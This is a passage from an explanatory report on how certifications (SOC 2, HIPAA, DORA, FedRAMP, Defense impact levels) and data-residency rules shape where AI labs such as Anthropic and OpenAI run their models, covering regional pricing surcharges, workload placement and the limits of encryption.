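| SOC 2 Type II audit | Show an outside auditor that its security controls worked over a period | 3 to 12 months of evidence, plus the auditor's report |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Sign a contract accepting legal duties, control access to buildings and disks, report breaches | No government approval, so only as long as the contract takes |
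| EU financial rules (DORA) | State where it processes data, and let banks and their regulators inspect | No general approval, but each bank makes its own checks |
| FedRAMP High | Meet about 410 security controls, pass an independent assessment, report continuously | Often a year or more |
| Defense Department Impact Level 5 | Keep data in the US, apart from non-government customers, with limits on who may run the systems | Usually several months on top of FedRAMP |
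| Defense Department Impact Level 6 | Handle data classified up to Secret, with cleared US citizens and a classified network | Longest, especially for a new building |

No law requires SOC 2, a private standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, but many businesses won't buy software without it. A Type I report describes controls on a single date, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over several months. A new neocloud therefore can't get a Type II report in its first few weeks, however good its security is, but an established cloud company can add a new building to its next audit.

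A lab's SOC 2 report may include little about the companies that host its computers. The auditor can leave out a hosting company's controls and assume that the company has its own report, so a careful customer asks for both. Anthropic gives customers its audit reports on request and lets them run their own audit once a year at their own expense, but this audit right covers Anthropic's controls and doesn't mention a hosting company's building.

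HIPAA has no official certificate. A hospital signs a business associate agreement with the lab, and the lab needs a similar one with any host that handles patient records. Among Anthropic's subscription plans, only the Enterprise ones offer a HIPAA-ready service, according to Anthropic's pricing page. Businesses can also get one through the Claude API, the interface for other companies' software, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal Claude Pro account, which SpaceX's machines help to serve, doesn't have that protection.

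The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. Their technology contracts must name the countries where a supplier processes data and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. If the service supports an important function, the customer and its regulator must also be able to inspect the supplier, and the customer needs a plan for leaving it.

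This affects reservations because the lab has to obtain inspection rights from its own compute provider, which is easiest before it signs the contract. A lab that forgets to ask could be left with five years of capacity that its banking customers can't use for important work.

### Government approval

American federal agencies generally buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a service's security once so that agencies don't each have to. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe damage, such as some police and health records. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers more sensitive information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified as secret.

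Labs can save a lot of time by running their models inside a cloud that already has approval. The cloud company has shown that its buildings, guards and networks meet the standard, so assessors can concentrate on what the lab has added. Amazon sells Claude in GovCloud, its separate set of US regions for government work, and Anthropic's subprocessor list includes Palantir's federal cloud.

A faster FedRAMP process for less sensitive data began in 2025 and aims to approve services in weeks. Even so, a lab has little reason to seek FedRAMP High approval for a cluster it could lose on 90 days' notice, since the machines could be gone before approval arrived. Government work favours long contracts with the hyperscalers.

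### What it costs to keep data in one place

Data residency can mean storing files in a country or also running the model there. Anthropic treats these as separate settings. A customer can restrict each request to machines in the US or let it run anywhere Anthropic operates, which by default includes parts of Europe, Asia and Australia. Storage is available only in the US. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, the US-only setting for Enterprise plans doesn't control connected services such as Slack, which may process data abroad.

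Anthropic charges 10% extra for US-only requests on Claude 4.6 and later models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same surcharge for regional processing with models released since 5 March 2026, and for its FedRAMP service. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives these prices for Claude Opus 5 from 31 August. The last column applies them to a customer that would otherwise spend $2.2 million a year.

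| Where requests run | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Added to a $2.2 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | $5.00 | $25.00 | Nothing |
| US only, bought from Anthropic | $5.50 | $27.50 | $220,000 |
| One region, through Amazon or Google | $5.50 | $27.50 | $220,000 |
| AWS GovCloud | $6.00 | $30.00 | $440,000 |

The $2.2 million is the average for Anthropic's large customers. In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and brought in $26.1 billion between them, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies:

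- $26.1 billion ÷ 11,900 ≈ $2.2 million each
- 10% of $2.2 million ≈ $220,000

A few very large customers raise that average. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share held for the full year, the other large customers spent an average of about $1.45 million each and would pay a surcharge of $145,000. The five largest would each pay a surcharge of around $175 million if all their requests had to stay in one region, though customers of that size surely negotiate.

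Most customers don't have to pay the surcharge on every request, because they can set the location for each one. A company with sensitive data in a fifth of its work would pay only $44,000 more on a $2.2 million bill. Some of that bill may be for subscriptions, not tokens.

Processing requests only in the customer's region costs the lab more because it can't use idle machines elsewhere. Suppose two regions each need 100,000 GPUs at their own busiest hour and 50,000 when the other region is busiest. The lab needs 150,000 GPUs in total if it can send requests to either region, but 200,000, a third more, if it must keep the regions separate.

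The 10% surcharge probably covers the added cost easily. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times its cost of serving customers, so a 10% price rise would pay for a 68% increase in the cost of serving a request. The labs may be charging this much partly because regulated customers have few alternatives.

Customers may also have to accept older models and fewer features. OpenAI offers to run models inside the United Arab Emirates, one of only three places where it had this option in August, but the UAE service supported only the older GPT-5.2 and excluded image generation, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Authentication and analytics data could still leave the country. OpenAI may be keeping its newest weights out of the Emirates, which would be a sensible precaution, but a shortage of suitable machines could explain the restriction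 equally well.

A customer that needs Claude to run only in Europe has to use a cloud company, because Anthropic doesn't offer this directly. Anthropic says that finance, health and government customers increasingly need infrastructure in their own region, and its agreement with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Running the model in each new region also requires another copy of the weights, which has to be protected.

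### Sorting work by the data it uses

Most research and training uses no customer data, so labs can avoid most of these rules by running that work at sites that lack the approvals. Anthropic doesn't train on data from its Team and Enterprise plans by default. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so roughly half of its machines may not have needed any customer's approval.

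Training can involve personal data too. Anthropic can train on conversations from its consumer plans unless the user opts out. Privacy laws still apply to those conversations after they reach a training cluster, even though business customers have no say in which cluster Anthropic uses.

The sites left over after customer workloads are placed are also not necessarily the best ones for research. A cheap building with no audits may be legally fine for training but a terrible place to keep the weights of next year's unreleased model.

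Anthropic leases Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a rival, which makes it a poor choice for running unreleased models. SpaceX also isn't on the list of companies that handle business data. Serving public models to individual subscribers avoids both problems. On the day it announced the lease, Anthropic also raised limits for business customers, including those on its Enterprise plans and API, and credited SpaceX along with its other compute deals. Moving consumer traffic to Colossus probably freed machines in the approved clouds, so the lease could add capacity for business customers without giving SpaceX their data.

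A lab can't keep doing this indefinitely. Once all its consumer traffic has moved, additional unapproved capacity is useful only for research.

### Does encryption make location unimportant?

Some customers may wonder why they should pay for a particular location, since a server in Ohio seems as good as one in Frankfurt if nobody can read their data and none of it is kept. The lab encrypts the data on disks and in transit, and eligible customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the lab doesn't keep their prompts or answers afterwards. Confidential computing should also stop the machine's operator from reading a request while the model works on it.

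An analyst named Tyagi estimates in *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers* that local storage alone removes 70–80% of the compliance trouble for regulated companies, because most care about where data is stored and not where a model briefly processes it. Storing data abroad also gives less legal protection than customers may expect, since American courts can still order an American company to hand over data it holds in Frankfurt.

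The companies that host a model still handle customer data under zero retention, however, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it. When a customer has zero retention, Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder drop off OpenAI's list of companies that handle data from its API, but Microsoft, CoreWeave and the other compute suppliers stay on it.

Encryption may not reduce legal obligations much either. The US health department's guidance treats a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records as a business associate even if it has no key, so a hospital still needs the right contracts with a host that can't read the records. Tyagi says that for a defence agency, even a "temporary inference hop to the US" is a cross-border data flow. Better encryption won't change that until the agency changes its rules.
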